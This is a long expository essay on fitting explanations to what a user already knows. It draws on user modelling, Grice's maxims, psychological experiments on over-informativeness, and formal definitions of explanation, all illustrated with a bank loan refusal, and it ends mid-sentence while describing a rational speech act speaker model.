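# Leaving out what the user already knows: modelling a user's knowledge and expectations to choose what an explanation says

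## What does it mean to fit an explanation to what someone already knows?

Fitting an explanation to a person means choosing what to say and what to leave out based on what that person already knows and expects. Doctors do this when they explain a diagnosis to a colleague using test results and to the patient using symptoms. Programmers were trying to make software do it by the early 1980s. *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (Kass and Finin) describes how Wallis and Shortliffe in 1982 used a user's level of expertise to control how much explanation the user got. Researchers now study the problem in explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for showing why a model produced its output, and in work on language models. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that common training methods reward a comprehensive answer in a single message, and that a dense reply suited to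 a doctor can confuse a patient who typed the same question.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) mentions a loan applicant with three current loans who cannot get a new one until she repays one of them. Suppose the three are a car loan arranged by the dealer, a student loan and a store card, and that she has never asked a bank for money before. The bank's software has to explain the refusal twice, once to her and once to a loan officer who has just taken on the case.

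| Statement | Loan officer | First-time applicant |
|---|---|---|
| She owes money on a car loan, a student loan and a store card. | Needs it: has not read her file | Knows it |
| The bank makes no new loan to anyone with three loans open. | Knows it | Needs it |
| A store card counts as a loan. | Knows it | Needs it: believes the opposite |
| Repaying any one of the three would remove the obstacle. | Works it out at once | Could work it out, but may not |

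The officer needs the top line and the applicant needs the other three, so neither explanation is a shortened version of the other.

Knowledge explains only part of the difference. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank's loan model with three audiences. A loan officer wants to check that a recommendation is justified, and may be helped most by seeing similar past applicants. A refused applicant wants to know which few factors he could change. An executive cares little about any single case and wants assurance that the model behaves reasonably overall. These people would want different things even if they all knew the same facts. The officer in the table can skip the advice about repayment partly because she can infer it and partly because she doesn't have to repay the loan.

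### The vocabulary

The explainer is the person or system that gives an explanation, the explainee is the person it is for, and the explanandum is what needs explaining, here the refusal. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) uses these terms for everyday explanations, in which the explainer and explainee both shape what gets said.

An explainee's mental model is her understanding of how the system or the domain works, and it can lack detail. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) distinguishes a functional model, such as knowing that the switch turns on the bulb, from a structural one, which includes the circuit and the current. Our applicant's model of lending is functional at best. She thinks that you apply, the bank looks at your salary, and you get the money.

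A user model is a system's stored estimate of what a particular user knows, believes and expects. Kass and Finin (1988) concentrate on explicit models, which keep information about the user in a separate module where the program can reason about it. They would also store the user's goals, capabilities and attitudes there. They start from a broader definition, any knowledge about the user that a system uses to improve the interaction, but object that it would include even a FORTRAN compiler, because its design relies on assumptions about programmers.

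The user model may not match the user's mental model. A bank might record that the applicant knows the three-loan rule because its website has a page about it, but she may never have opened the page.

Common ground is what both parties know and know that they share. Walker, in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, describes it as the set of beliefs that the speakers assume to be mutual. It is smaller than the overlap between two people's knowledge, so a fact that both already know can still be worth stating. For example, the bank and the applicant both know about her store card, but she doesn't know that the bank knows. If the bank writes only that she has three loans open, she may count two and suspect that someone has mixed up her file.

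A knowledge gap is something the explainee does not know or has wrong, and needs in order to understand the explanandum. The applicant does not know which statistical method the bank uses, but this is not a knowledge gap because she does not need it to understand the refusal. How much someone needs to know depends on the person. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1983 BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman answered that a proper explanation would have to take account of the reporter's background, and that each answer could raise new questions.

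### Missing, mistaken or unconnected

An explainee who does not understand the refusal may lack a fact, have a fact wrong, or know all the facts but not see how they lead to the outcome. A system that records only "does not understand" cannot determine which of these problems its explanation should address.

A missing fact is the easy case. Chi's *Three Types of Conceptual Change* gives the example of a student who does not know that the human heart has four chambers. When she is told this, she adds it to what she knows. The bank's three-loan rule is the same kind of fact for the applicant.

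Correcting a false belief takes more than adding a statement, because the user also has to give up the old belief. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) defines an explanation as a pair of sets, one of statements to add to the user's beliefs and one of statements to withdraw. Let *a* stand for "the store card counts as a loan" and *b* for "the bank refuses". Once the applicant has heard the three-loan rule, she believes that *a* would lead to *b* (¬*a* ∨ *b*), but she also believes ¬*a*. Adding *a* alone would leave her with a contradiction, so the explanation also withdraws ¬*a*. She is left with {*a*, ¬*a* ∨ *b*}, from which *b* follows.

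People sometimes need less explicit correction than the logic requires. Chi describes a study of twelve eighth-grade students who held 31 stable false beliefs about the circulation of the blood, for instance that all blood vessels have valves. After reading a text that directly refuted those beliefs, the students correctly revised 71% of them. But simply stating the truth could also work. Some students dropped the idea that the heart oxygenates blood after reading only that the lungs do, so they must have withdrawn the false belief themselves. The study was small, and Chi warns that other false beliefs are much more stubborn. Telling people that a thrown object does not contain an internal force does not make them understand motion. A mistaken idea about store cards is probably more like the false belief about valves than the one about thrown objects.

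An explainee may also have the facts but not have connected them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) treat this as a separate problem in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, their survey of planning systems, which are programs that work out sequences of actions. A user may reject a plan because her model of the task differs from the system's, or she may have the same model but be unable to compute what the system computed. In the second case, she needs the chain of steps from an action to the goal, or a simpler version of the problem, rather than more facts about the task. Where her model and reasoning ability both match the system's, Chakraborti and colleagues see no need to explain anything.

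Either the reader or an algorithm can supply the missing reasoning. Sokol and Flach (2021) use the example of a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a branching series of questions. A reader who knows how such trees work can follow a small one unaided, but for a large one, an algorithm has to search the branches and show the reader the relevant comparison.

American rules on loan refusals let lenders leave out the link between a fact about the applicant and the refusal. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the US consumer-finance regulator, a lender must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If its scoring system penalised the age of the applicant's car, it must give "age of automobile"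 as a reason, even if the relation to creditworthiness may not be clear to her. She already knows how old her car is. She learns from the notice that its age mattered, which is useful, but she still needs to know why it mattered for the notice to work as an explanation.

### Knowing and expecting

An expectation is what the user thought would happen before seeing the outcome. Two people with the same knowledge can expect the same outcome for different reasons, and those reasons determine which missing fact an explanation should give first. Suppose a bank rejects two applicants under a rule against lending to people with three open loans. Both earn well, and both have read that the bank approved such applications last year. Neither knows that the rule is new or that a high salary cannot offset it. If one expected approval because of her salary, the explanation should first tell her that salary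 cannot offset the rule, whereas an applicant who relied on last year's approvals should first learn when the rule was introduced.

The foil is the alternative a user has in mind, the Q in "why P rather than Q?" Users often don't state it, so the system has to guess it or ask.

Expectation also affects whether people want an explanation. Sokol and Flach hold that when a prediction matches what users expect, the reasoning behind it mostly won't matter to them, unless its logic is badly flawed or conflicts with general knowledge. When the prediction surprises them, they compare the explanation with their mental model, and the explainer should find and fill the gaps. This seems right about when people ask for explanations, but it is incomplete as a rule for when to give them. An applicant who expects a refusal because she thinks the bank turns down everyone under thirty will take the refusal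 as confirmation, ask nothing and keep her false belief. According to the 2021 paper, people also want explanations to learn something or to finish a task.

### Five requirements

*Explainability Fact Sheets* is a checklist for methods that explain predictive models. Sokol and Flach compiled it from the XAI literature and social science. Eleven of its entries concern usability, meaning how an explanation works for the person receiving it, and five of those relate to what the person already knows.

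To personalise an explanation, the explainer models the user's background knowledge and mental model and adjusts the explanation to them, either during an interaction or by building the information in beforehand. Sokol and Flach link this to the maxim of relation, the philosopher Paul Grice's rule to say only what is relevant, and conclude that a system has to "know" what the user knows and expects before it can choose the explanation's content.

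A novel explanation avoids the mundane or expected and points to something surprising, such as a rare feature value. A coherent explanation is consistent with the user's prior knowledge. Sokol and Flach say that both properties depend on having the user's mental model, because without it there is nothing for the explanation to be coherent with and no way to judge what is new. An explanation's complexity should also suit the recipient, so a patient should hear about observable symptoms rather than the underlying biology. Complexity depends less on a user model, because a designer can let users adjust the level themselves or keep every explanation as simple as possible by default. Only choosing the level automatically seems to require a user model.

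The goals of novelty and coherence conflict. Sokol and Flach observe that people more readily accept arguments that agree with their beliefs and tend to ignore information that does not. A system tuned for acceptance would therefore never mention the store card. To guard against this, they say an explanation should stay consistent with the user's mental model as long as that model is correct. To follow this rule, a system has to record which of the user's beliefs are false as well as which facts the user is missing.

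Sokol and Flach define parsimony as aiming to "fill in the most gaps with the fewest arguments". Read strictly, this needs a user model as much as the others do, since the gaps are the user's, and one way to achieve it is to leave out premises she already has. But they add that parsimony can reduce complexity "regardless of the explainee's background knowledge", for example by using as few conditions as possible in a statement of what would have changed the decision. In *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, a set of slides on the same checklist, Sokol reduces parsimony to the question "How short is it?", which anyone can answer by counting words. He describes novelty as not stating the obvious, which can be checked only by considering who would find it obvious.

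In 2021, Sokol and Flach judged, from reading the literature rather than from measurement, that personalisation was the hardest item on the list to satisfy, along with the coherence, novelty and complexity that depend on it. They argue that background knowledge and mental models are vague, often undefined, and hard to extract from a person. Their suggested workarounds are to design for a known audience, let users steer the explanation, or say less, which mostly avoids estimating either. Atakishiyev and colleagues likewise found that the most common XAI methods describe a model's inner workings without regard to who will read the description.

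### Shorter for everyone, or shorter for one reader

An explanation can leave things out to be brief or because the user already knows them. The CFPB commentary aims for brevity when it advises that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". This advice applies to every applicant, whatever she knows. The lender keeps the reasons that weighed most in the decision and may, for instance, pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. The heaviest factor heads the notice even if she already understands it. The same kind of brevity works well in a map of an underground railway, which leaves out scale and true distance for all passengers because none of them needs either to change trains.

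Fitted omission leaves out a statement because this particular user already knows it. If another recipient would get the same text, the writer was being brief, but if different statements would be left out, the writer consulted a user model. An explanation can combine brevity and fitted omission, as when a lender keeps to a limit of four reasons and chooses ones the applicant could not have guessed.

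Shortening an explanation risks oversimplifying it, which a designer can discover by testing one text on a sample of readers. Leaving out what a particular user is thought to know fails when the estimate of her knowledge is wrong. This happens to one user at a time, and the text she receives may look complete to everyone else.

Even a correct estimate of what the user knows does not always justify leaving it out. Walker uses "redundancy constraint" for the rule that a speaker should not say what the hearer already knows or could infer, and lists four assumptions behind it: that people can always recall everything they know, that they draw every logical consequence, that the number of utterances is the only thing worth reducing, and that hearers accept whatever they are told. Speakers do not act as if these assumptions were true. In 55 dialogues from a radio programme on personal finance,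 Walker found that about 12% of utterances repeated something already said or implied. In one dialogue, the host explains that people in an existing pension plan could not open a certain retirement account, the caller replies that his employer has a pension, and the host then spells out that the caller is not eligible.

A count like this shows a habit but does not prove that the repetition helped anyone. Walker's explanation is still plausible. In one of her examples, two people are walking to work, and one proposes Walnut Street because it is shorter. The other already knew that but may not have had it in mind while deciding, and the reminder gives her a reason to agree. Similarly, the applicant with the store card has known about it for years but has had no reason to connect it with a loan.

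## What do the maxims of quantity and relation ask of an explanation?

Under Walker's redundancy constraint, a speaker never says what the hearer already knows or could infer. Grice's rules for conversation, which he presented in lectures at Harvard in 1967, are less strict. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that people in conversation usually share a purpose, or at least a direction. He concluded that each person should make a contribution "such as is required" by that purpose at that stage of the exchange. He called this the cooperative principle and sorted the more specific rules under it, the maxims, into four categories. The letters in the table are addressed to the refused loan applicant.

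| Category | What the speaker should do | A refusal letter that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Be as informative as the exchange requires | "Your application did not meet our criteria." |
| Quantity | Be no more informative than it requires | Gives the opening date and every past balance of all three loans |
| Quality | Say nothing you believe false or lack evidence for | Blames her salary, which played no part |
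| Relation | Be relevant | Describes the bank's savings accounts |
| Manner | Be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly | Cites "aggregate open-tradeline exposure" |

The maxim of quantity sets both a minimum and a maximum on how much to say. Grice illustrated it with car repair, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. He illustrated the maxim of relation with baking. A cook who is mixing ingredients does not want a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth may be useful later.

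Grice called the maxim against saying too much "disputable", because saying too much might only waste time. But he also noted that extra information can raise side issues, and that hearers may look for a point in it that isn't there. He then wondered whether he needed the maxim at all, because a speaker who sticks to what is relevant won't say too much.

### Explaining as a kind of conversation

Grice meant his maxims to apply to all conversation. In a 1990 article, the psychologist Denis Hilton applied them to explanations of why something happened, arguing that explaining is something one person does for another. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, splits the work into two stages. The explainer first looks for the account that is most probably true, and then "tunes" it to answer a particular person's question. Several statements may be equally true by the second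 stage, so the explainer has to choose between them by asking which would be informative, relevant and clear to this listener.

Hilton's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded soon after its launch in 1986. Suppose someone who knows nothing about rockets asks why, and hears that the launch took place in cold weather. The answer is true, but she won't see its relevance unless she knows that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that rubber stiffens in the cold. If she already knows about the weather, an informative answer would describe how the seals performed. If she doesn't know the engineers' word "O-ring", the explainer should say "rubber seal". Even the answer's quality, meaning its truth, depends on the rest of the explanation. Investigators at one point suspected that the blast of lift-off had thrown ice against the shuttle and punctured its skin. Someone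 who says "cold weather" and means the ice is giving the wrong explanation, even though the words are correct.

Hilton also tested whether people can find an explanation worse without finding it less true. Participants read that a hammer hit a watch and the watch broke, and "because the hammer hit it" seems a good explanation. When they learned that this was a routine test in a factory, they rated the explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, but believed it just as much as before. The hammer blow was now something they could take for granted. In another story, a man blamed his lung cancer on the factory where he worked, and participants doubted that this was true once they heard that he smoked heavily and that cancer ran in his family. These are ratings of short invented stories, but they separate the two ways new knowledge can spoil an explanation, by making it obvious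 or by making it doubtful.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this model to researchers in explainable AI. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation, and complains that most of his colleagues had relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He builds on Hilton's point that the verb "explain" takes three terms, as in "Someone explains something to someone," and concludes that an explainer should skip the causes she thinks the explainee already knows. He adds that the maxims apply to charts as well as sentences, and that a system which explains every decision unprompted risks becoming more distracting as its user learns how it behaves. An earlier explanation program, Weiner's BLAH, kept a simple model of what the user knew, and Weiner cited Grice to justify it.

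Miller's wording emphasises brevity more than Grice's does. In quoting the cooperative principle, he writes "as much as is required" where Grice wrote "such as is required", and in one summary he shortens the maxim of quantity to "only say as much as is necessary". His full list of the maxims includes the requirement to say enough, but a designer who worked from the summary would have no reason to object to "Your application did not meet our criteria", which is short and true but doesn't help the applicant.

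### Relevance depends on the reader

Following the maxim of relation requires a user model, even a crude one, because relevance depends on the reader. The sentence about the store card helps the applicant but wastes the loan officer's time, so the bank can't check its relevance against its own files as it can check its truth.

The model must also cover what the user is asking. Hilton points out that someone asking what was wrong with the shuttle's design should hear about the seals, while someone asking what was wrong with the decision to launch should hear about the cold, though both answers come from the same causal story. The question may also have an unstated foil.

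People can infer an asker's interests from very little information. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. They fitted their explanations to the researcher's interests, which they could infer only from the affiliation. The two researchers presumably knew the same amount about the murders, so a user model that recorded only knowledge would not have distinguished between them.

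Quantity also depends on the reader because knowing one fact can make another more informative. Hilton describes a study in which people judged possible explanations of why John stopped at a restaurant. That John had money in his pocket explains little by itself, but people judged it more informative and more relevant when they already knew he was hungry, since a hungry man still has to be able to pay. A system that only checks whether the user knows each statement will therefore miss something, because a statement's value also depends on which others the user knows.

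An explainer cannot foresee everything a listener will do with an answer. Grice compares information to money, which people often give without knowing how the recipient will spend it. He suggests including a detail if it would let the hearer answer a variety of further questions herself. If the bank tells the applicant that "repaying any one of the three would remove the obstacle", she can work out whether she has to sell the car, whether repaying the small debt is enough, and roughly when to apply again, so the bank does not need to guess which of these she cares about.

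### What an unneeded statement suggests

Suppose A asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B answers that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B hasn't said why prison is relevant, but A assumes that B is cooperating, looks for a thought that would make the remark relevant, and concludes that B thinks the friend might steal. Grice calls a thought conveyed this way an implicature, and the listener relies on common ground to work it out.

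A redundant sentence in an explanation can also make the reader look for a reason it was included. Suppose the bank's letter states the rule about three loans and then adds, "You have a student loan." The applicant knows this and assumes that the bank knows she does. If she tries to work out why the bank told her, she will probably conclude that the student loan is the problem. She may then spend years paying it off when paying off the store card would have been enough.

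Too much evidence can also make a listener doubt a claim. Suppose someone asks whether something is true, and is told that it is, that it is certain, and what the proof is. Grice thought that a listener who takes the extra detail as deliberate will infer that the matter is controversial. By the same reasoning, a diagnostic program that gives a page of evidence for an ordinary result could make a doctor doubt it. Grice was analysing imagined exchanges, though, and collected no data.

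Miller describes an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which irrelevant facts made people's predictions less extreme. Participants predicted the grades of a student, David. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31, while others also received irrelevant facts about him. Those given the extra facts predicted better grades for the David who studied 3 hours, and worse grades for the one who studied 31, than people who saw only the hours. In a later experiment, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts about the person were a random selection, and the effect disappeared.

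This fits Grice's account well, since people gave weight to the irrelevant facts only while they could assume that someone had chosen them for a reason. Miller concludes that the less important links in a causal chain are likely to dilute the important ones. He may be right, but the participants were predicting an outcome rather than trying to understand one. The facts that diluted their judgments were also irrelevant, whereas a fact the user already knows can be highly relevant.

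The random-selection result also suggests a simple remedy. Grice notes that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause. If a bank has to list every debt on file, it can introduce the list with "These are all the credit agreements we have on record", and the applicant then has little reason to infer anything from the mention of the student loan.

Omissions also carry implicatures. In Grice's example, a teacher's reference for a philosophy candidate praises only his English and his attendance at tutorials. The reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know more and must realise that the reader wants to know it. Similarly, if a system leaves out a fact because its user model marks it as known, a user who does not know the reason may conclude that the fact played no part in what is being explained.

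How much people infer from a statement depends on who they think made it. Dodd and Bradshaw, whose work Miller summarises, gave people an account of a car accident from either a neutral bystander or the driver. When the bystander's account presupposed something false, people later recalled the falsehood as fact, even when they had observed the truth themselves, but they did not do this with the driver's account. Miller expects users who distrust a system's decisions to suspect its explanations of bias too. Users who think the system is neutral may instead accept whatever it presupposes, including its mistakes about them.

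### The same assault, explained to different listeners

Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, studied how people explain an event when they know what the listener doesn't know. As Miller describes the procedure, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a fight at school. The report contained information about George and about the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then had to explain why George had attacked the other person to a researcher posing as another participant. The experimenters told participants beforehand that this listener knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither.

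Speakers picked single causes that they believed the listener didn't know about. If the listener already knew about George, they cited the fight, and vice versa. They also chose abnormal causes, features that made this case unlike the usual run of events. In a second experiment, Slugoski and colleagues replicated the basic finding and showed that speakers changed their explanation when they thought enquirers knew different things about the event.

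Based on earlier work, they also expected high self-monitors, people who watch how they come across and adjust their behaviour to the company, to tailor their explanations more than others. If anything, high self-monitors tailored them less. Perhaps matching a cause to the listener is an ordinary part of answering a why-question and takes no special social talent.

This is direct evidence that people follow the rule of leaving out causes the listener already knows, at least under easy conditions. The experimenters told the speakers what the listener knew, which a real explainer has to estimate. The report also came in two separate parts, so it was clear which causes were new to whom. Because the listener was a researcher playing a role, the study tested how speakers choose which causes to mention, but not whether their choices help anyone understand.

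### Vague rules and conflicting ones

Grice's maxim of relation is "Be relevant", and he admitted that this short wording hides problems he found "exceedingly difficult". He did not know what kinds of relevance there are, how relevance shifts during a conversation, or how to allow for legitimate changes of subject. He hoped to show that following the maxims is rational, but he doubted that he could do so until he understood relevance better. He also does not supply a test of whether a given fact is relevant to a given user's question, which a programmer would need to implement the maxim.

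The maxims can also conflict. In Grice's example, A is planning a holiday in France and asks where a friend lives, and B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." A needs more detail, but B doesn't know the town and could only guess. People who explain complicated events face this problem repeatedly. Hilton found that the *New York Times* spent much of its *Challenger* coverage making a vague cause more specific. "Something about the booster rocket" was probably true but not very useful. Each more exact version told readers more but was more likely to be wrong.

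The maxim of quantity's limit on how much to say can conflict with the maxim of relation. A listener who knows that the seals were rubber may still need to hear it again alongside the cold weather to see why the weather mattered. Grice offers only a rough ranking of the maxims for such cases, with no rule for weighing a shorter text against a clearer connection. He says that people judge a long-winded speaker more mildly than one who says something he believes to be false, and he considers treating truthfulness as a precondition for the other maxims.

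A speaker who cannot or will not meet a maxim can at least say so. Grice calls this opting out, and his example is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." A bank that won't reveal how it detects fraud can tell the applicant that it is holding something back. If it gives her only part of the reason without saying so, she may well assume she has been told everything.

An explanation sometimes needs a fact the listener already knows, because she doubts the conclusion. Antaki and Leudar (1992), in *Explaining in conversation*, analysed one conversation and found that most of what looked like causal explanation was people backing up their claims. Miller repeats their example, "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This explains the heat to someone who has felt the water, but if the listener thinks the water is cold, it is an argument that the water is hot, and it works best if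 she already knows that the heating is on.

An applicant who suspects a mix-up in her file is like the person who thinks the water is cold, and she may need to see her three loans listed. We can't tell from one conversation how common such cases are, but they pose a difficulty for Miller's rule, because a system that skipped every fact she already knew would leave out the premises she is ready to accept.

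### When people say more than they need to

A speaker who gave no more information than needed, as the maxim of quantity requires, would not say "the apple on the towel" when there is only one apple. Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006) tested this with ten students in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* Each student looked at a series of pictures and told a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters, which object to move and where. The students specified which apple they meant 98% of the time when the picture had two, but they also added a description such as "on the towel" in 30% of trials with only one.

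Listeners did not seem to mind unneeded descriptions much. Another 22 students rated recorded instructions from 1 to 5. In scenes with a single apple, instructions with an unneeded description averaged higher than those without (4.52 against 4.02), but this comparison is misleading because half of the concise instructions were ambiguous. In those, the apple had to move from one towel to another, and "put the apple on the towel" does not specify which towel. They scored only 3.12. Where the apple went into a box and the concise instruction lacked nothing, listeners preferred it by 4.91 to 4.3, as Grice would predict. Engelhardt and colleagues then repeated the test with "the other towel". The concise versions scored a few tenths of a point higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a third experiment, they tracked listeners' eyes and found movements after over-descriptions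 that could indicate confusion. They concluded that people are "only moderately Gricean".

Others thought this was too harsh. Davies and Katsos (2010) pointed out that people seldom over-inform when there are few objects and the differences between them are clear, and that listeners do seem to penalise over-informing. Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners ‘only moderately Gricean’?*, then reported that both speakers and listeners are sensitive to too much information as well as too little. The 2006 team replied in *Are listeners ‘fully’ Gricean?* that they had never claimed complete insensitivity, so by then the disagreement was largely about how sensitive people are.

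In *When redundancy is useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) question whether the extra words are surplus. They point out that speakers over-inform in regular patterns. People often say "the small blue pin" where "the small pin" would do, but they rarely add a size where the colour is enough. In one earlier experiment, speakers added an unneeded colour 27 to 28% of the time when the objects in the scene varied a lot and 4 to 10% when they varied little. People almost always mention the colour of a blue banana, but never that of a lone yellow one.

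Degen and colleagues explain these habits with a probabilistic model of speakers in which a word can fit an object more or less well, instead of being either true or false of it. "Small" may then leave some doubt about which pin the speaker means, and adding "blue" reduces that doubt. Without the colour, the listener might pick the wrong pin or have to work harder to find the right one.

We can infer little about explanations from the percentages in these experiments. An extra adjective takes a fraction of a second, and the listener can check it against the objects in front of her, whereas an extra premise takes a sentence, and she has to work out how it relates to the rest. Success is also easier to see with a description, because the listener picks up the right apple, than with an explanation, where she can follow every sentence and still not understand the outcome.

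The reasoning behind Degen's model applies better to explanations. A second adjective is worth adding when the first might not be enough to identify the object. Similarly, when an explainer isn't sure what the user knows, repeating one fact adds little length and may help if the user model is wrong. The store card resembles the blue banana in that it is the debt most worth naming, because the applicant wouldn't think of it as a loan. The dilution experiments, meanwhile, give designers a reason to leave out facts that have no bearing on the outcome. Together these results favour repeating a familiar fact that supports the explanation over adding a new one that doesn't, although neither Degen's team nor Tetlock's compared the two in an actual explanation.

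## How do formal theories of explanation account for what the listener knows?

Under Grice's maxims, the speaker has to judge whether a fact is worth telling. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to replace that judgment with a definition. They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of ways the world could be, as far as he can tell, and assess an explanation by how hearing it would change that set.

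### Reducing surprise

Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, argued that whether a set of sentences explains a fact depends on what the listener knew as well as on the sentences themselves. People usually ask "why?" about something they know happened but did not expect. For Gärdenfors, an explanation is information that would have made it less surprising.

The words "would have" matter here. Once the loan applicant has read the bank's letter, she is certain of the refusal, and nothing she learns can make her more certain. Gärdenfors therefore considers the beliefs she would hold if she gave up her belief in the refusal and kept as many of her other beliefs as she could. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, set out the definition from his 1988 book. Write Pr for the listener's present probabilities and Pr⁻ for her probabilities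 without the belief in the explanandum. A statement *X* explains a fact *E* if it meets two conditions:

- Pr⁻(*E* | *X*) > Pr⁻(*E*): learning *X* would have made *E* more probable.
- Pr(*X*) < 1: the listener does not already know *X*.

Suppose the applicant would have put the chance of a refusal at 10%, but at 95% if she had known about the three-loan rule and known that her store card counted. Those two facts then explain the refusal to her. Gärdenfors measures how well they explain it by subtracting the first probability from the second. Chajewska and Halpern prefer to divide, because subtraction treats a rise from 0.500001 to 0.51 the same as a rise from 0.000001 to 0.01.

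In one of the book's examples, Mr Johansson has lung cancer. The full explanation is that he worked in asbestos manufacturing for many years and that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer (the example's figure). A close friend who knows his job needs to be told only the statistic, while someone who knows about asbestos but not about Johansson needs to be told only his job. The definition therefore leaves out what each listener already knows, without a separate rule about brevity.

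The definition also accepts statements that explain nothing. A statement can repeat the fact to be explained and add any fact the listener is unsure of, such as how a coin landed. "The bank refused you, and the coin landed heads" raises the probability of the refusal to 1, so it counts as an explanation, and no explanation can score higher. Chajewska and Halpern also object that the definition ignores how likely an explanation is to be true. If a rare disease and a common one make a symptom equally probable, the definition rates them as equally good explanations.

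Even without these oddities, a statement can lower a listener's surprise without explaining the outcome. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) borrow an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon about a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. A listener who knows what the pills do, but not whether men can become pregnant, would find the outcome less surprising after hearing about the pills, even though the pills did not cause it.

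Chajewska and Halpern discuss a similar case. A doctor tells Bob that David has a disease, and Bob asks why. The doctor can't answer by naming a symptom, although the symptom makes the disease more probable. If Bob had asked why the doctor *believed* that David had it, the symptom would have been a good answer.

### Four conditions

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the idea that an explanation depends on the listener's knowledge, but replace the rise in probability with causation. They describe the world with a causal model *M*, a set of variables connected by equations. A context *u* gives values to the variables that factors outside the model determine, and the equations then determine the rest.

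To test whether a drought caused a fire, we change the drought variable, leave the other equations alone, and see whether the fire still happens. The full test also lets us set other variables to different values, so each of two arsonists can count as a cause even if either match by itself would have burned the forest down.

Let *K* be the set of contexts that the listener considers possible. A fact or combination of facts, *X* = *x*, explains *φ* relative to *K* if it meets four conditions.

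| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| EX1 | (*M*, *u*) ⊨ *φ* for every *u* in *K* | The listener is certain that the explanandum is true |
| EX2 | *X* = *x* is a sufficient cause of *φ* in (*M*, *u*) for every *u* in *K* where *X* = *x* | In every context where the explanation is true, it is a cause, possibly with irrelevant facts attached |
| EX3 | No subset of *X* satisfies EX2 | The explanation has no unneeded parts |
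| EX4 | *X* ≠ *x* for some *u* in *K*, and *X* = *x* for some *u*′ in *K* | The listener does not already know the explanation, but thinks it possible |

Under EX4, a fact the listener already knows can't be an explanation. Oxygen is a cause of a forest fire, but it can't explain the fire to anyone who knows that oxygen was present. The condition also leaves some events with no explanation. Suppose a forest burns down only if two people both drop matches, and the listener knows that they are the only possible arsonists and that nothing else could have caused the fire. She can work out from the fire that both of them dropped matches. No fact then satisfies EX4, and Halpern and Pearl say that she needs no explanation.

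This may seem to conflict with how people talk, because someone who discovers a fact and says "Aha! That explains it" is calling a fact she now knows an explanation. Halpern and Pearl reply that the fact explains the event relative to what she knew before the discovery.

Mr Johansson's friend is a harder case. Halpern and Pearl agree that someone who knows about the job may need to hear how asbestos is connected with cancer, so they offer a more general definition in which the listener can also be unsure of the causal model. An explanation is now a pair made up of causal information, such as "asbestos causes lung cancer", and an event, such as "he worked with asbestos". But EX4 still applies only to the event. Since the friend already knows the event, the pair does not count as an explanation for him, even though he lacked the causal information in it.

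Halpern later relaxed the condition. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) uses the version from his 2016 book, in which EX4 only separates "nontrivial" explanations from trivial ones. Suppose a fire needs both lightning and a match, and the listener knows about the lightning. Then "someone dropped a match" does explain the fire, but the explanation is trivial because she could have inferred the match from the fire.

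Suppose someone asks why Victoria is tanned and hears that she went to the Canary Islands. Gärdenfors accepted this as an explanation. Under EX2, Halpern and Pearl count it as only a partial one, because she might have had cloudy weather there and got her tan at a salon. If the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, the answer has a "goodness" of 0.9. A complete explanation would add that it was sunny, which most listeners would have assumed anyway.

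### Adding a speaker

Harding and colleagues want to derive what an explanation says about the sun from a model of the conversation. They add the speaker who chooses the words, whom Halpern and Pearl leave out. They model her with the rational speech act framework, a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. The framework puts Grice's account of conversation into probability theory, and it includes the "small blue pin" model of Degen and colleagues. Harding and colleagues use three agents, and each one after the first reasons about the one before.

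The *literal listener* takes a statement at face value. He starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each world *w* he considers possible, where a world is a causal model together with a context. When he hears a message *m*, he rules out the worlds in which it is false and rescales the rest:

P_literal(*w* | *m*) ∝ Prior(*w*) × (1 if *m* is true in *w*, otherwise 0)

"Because *X*" is true only in worlds where *X* was an actual cause of what is being explained, so nobody can truthfully explain a man's not becoming pregnant by citing the birth control pills he took.

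The *speaker* knows which world is the real one and wants to help. She assumes that the listener has some decision to make, with a reward for each action in each world. For every message she could send, she predicts what the literal listener would do and calculates the reward he would get, *U*(*m*, *w*). Then she subtracts the cost of producing and understanding the message:

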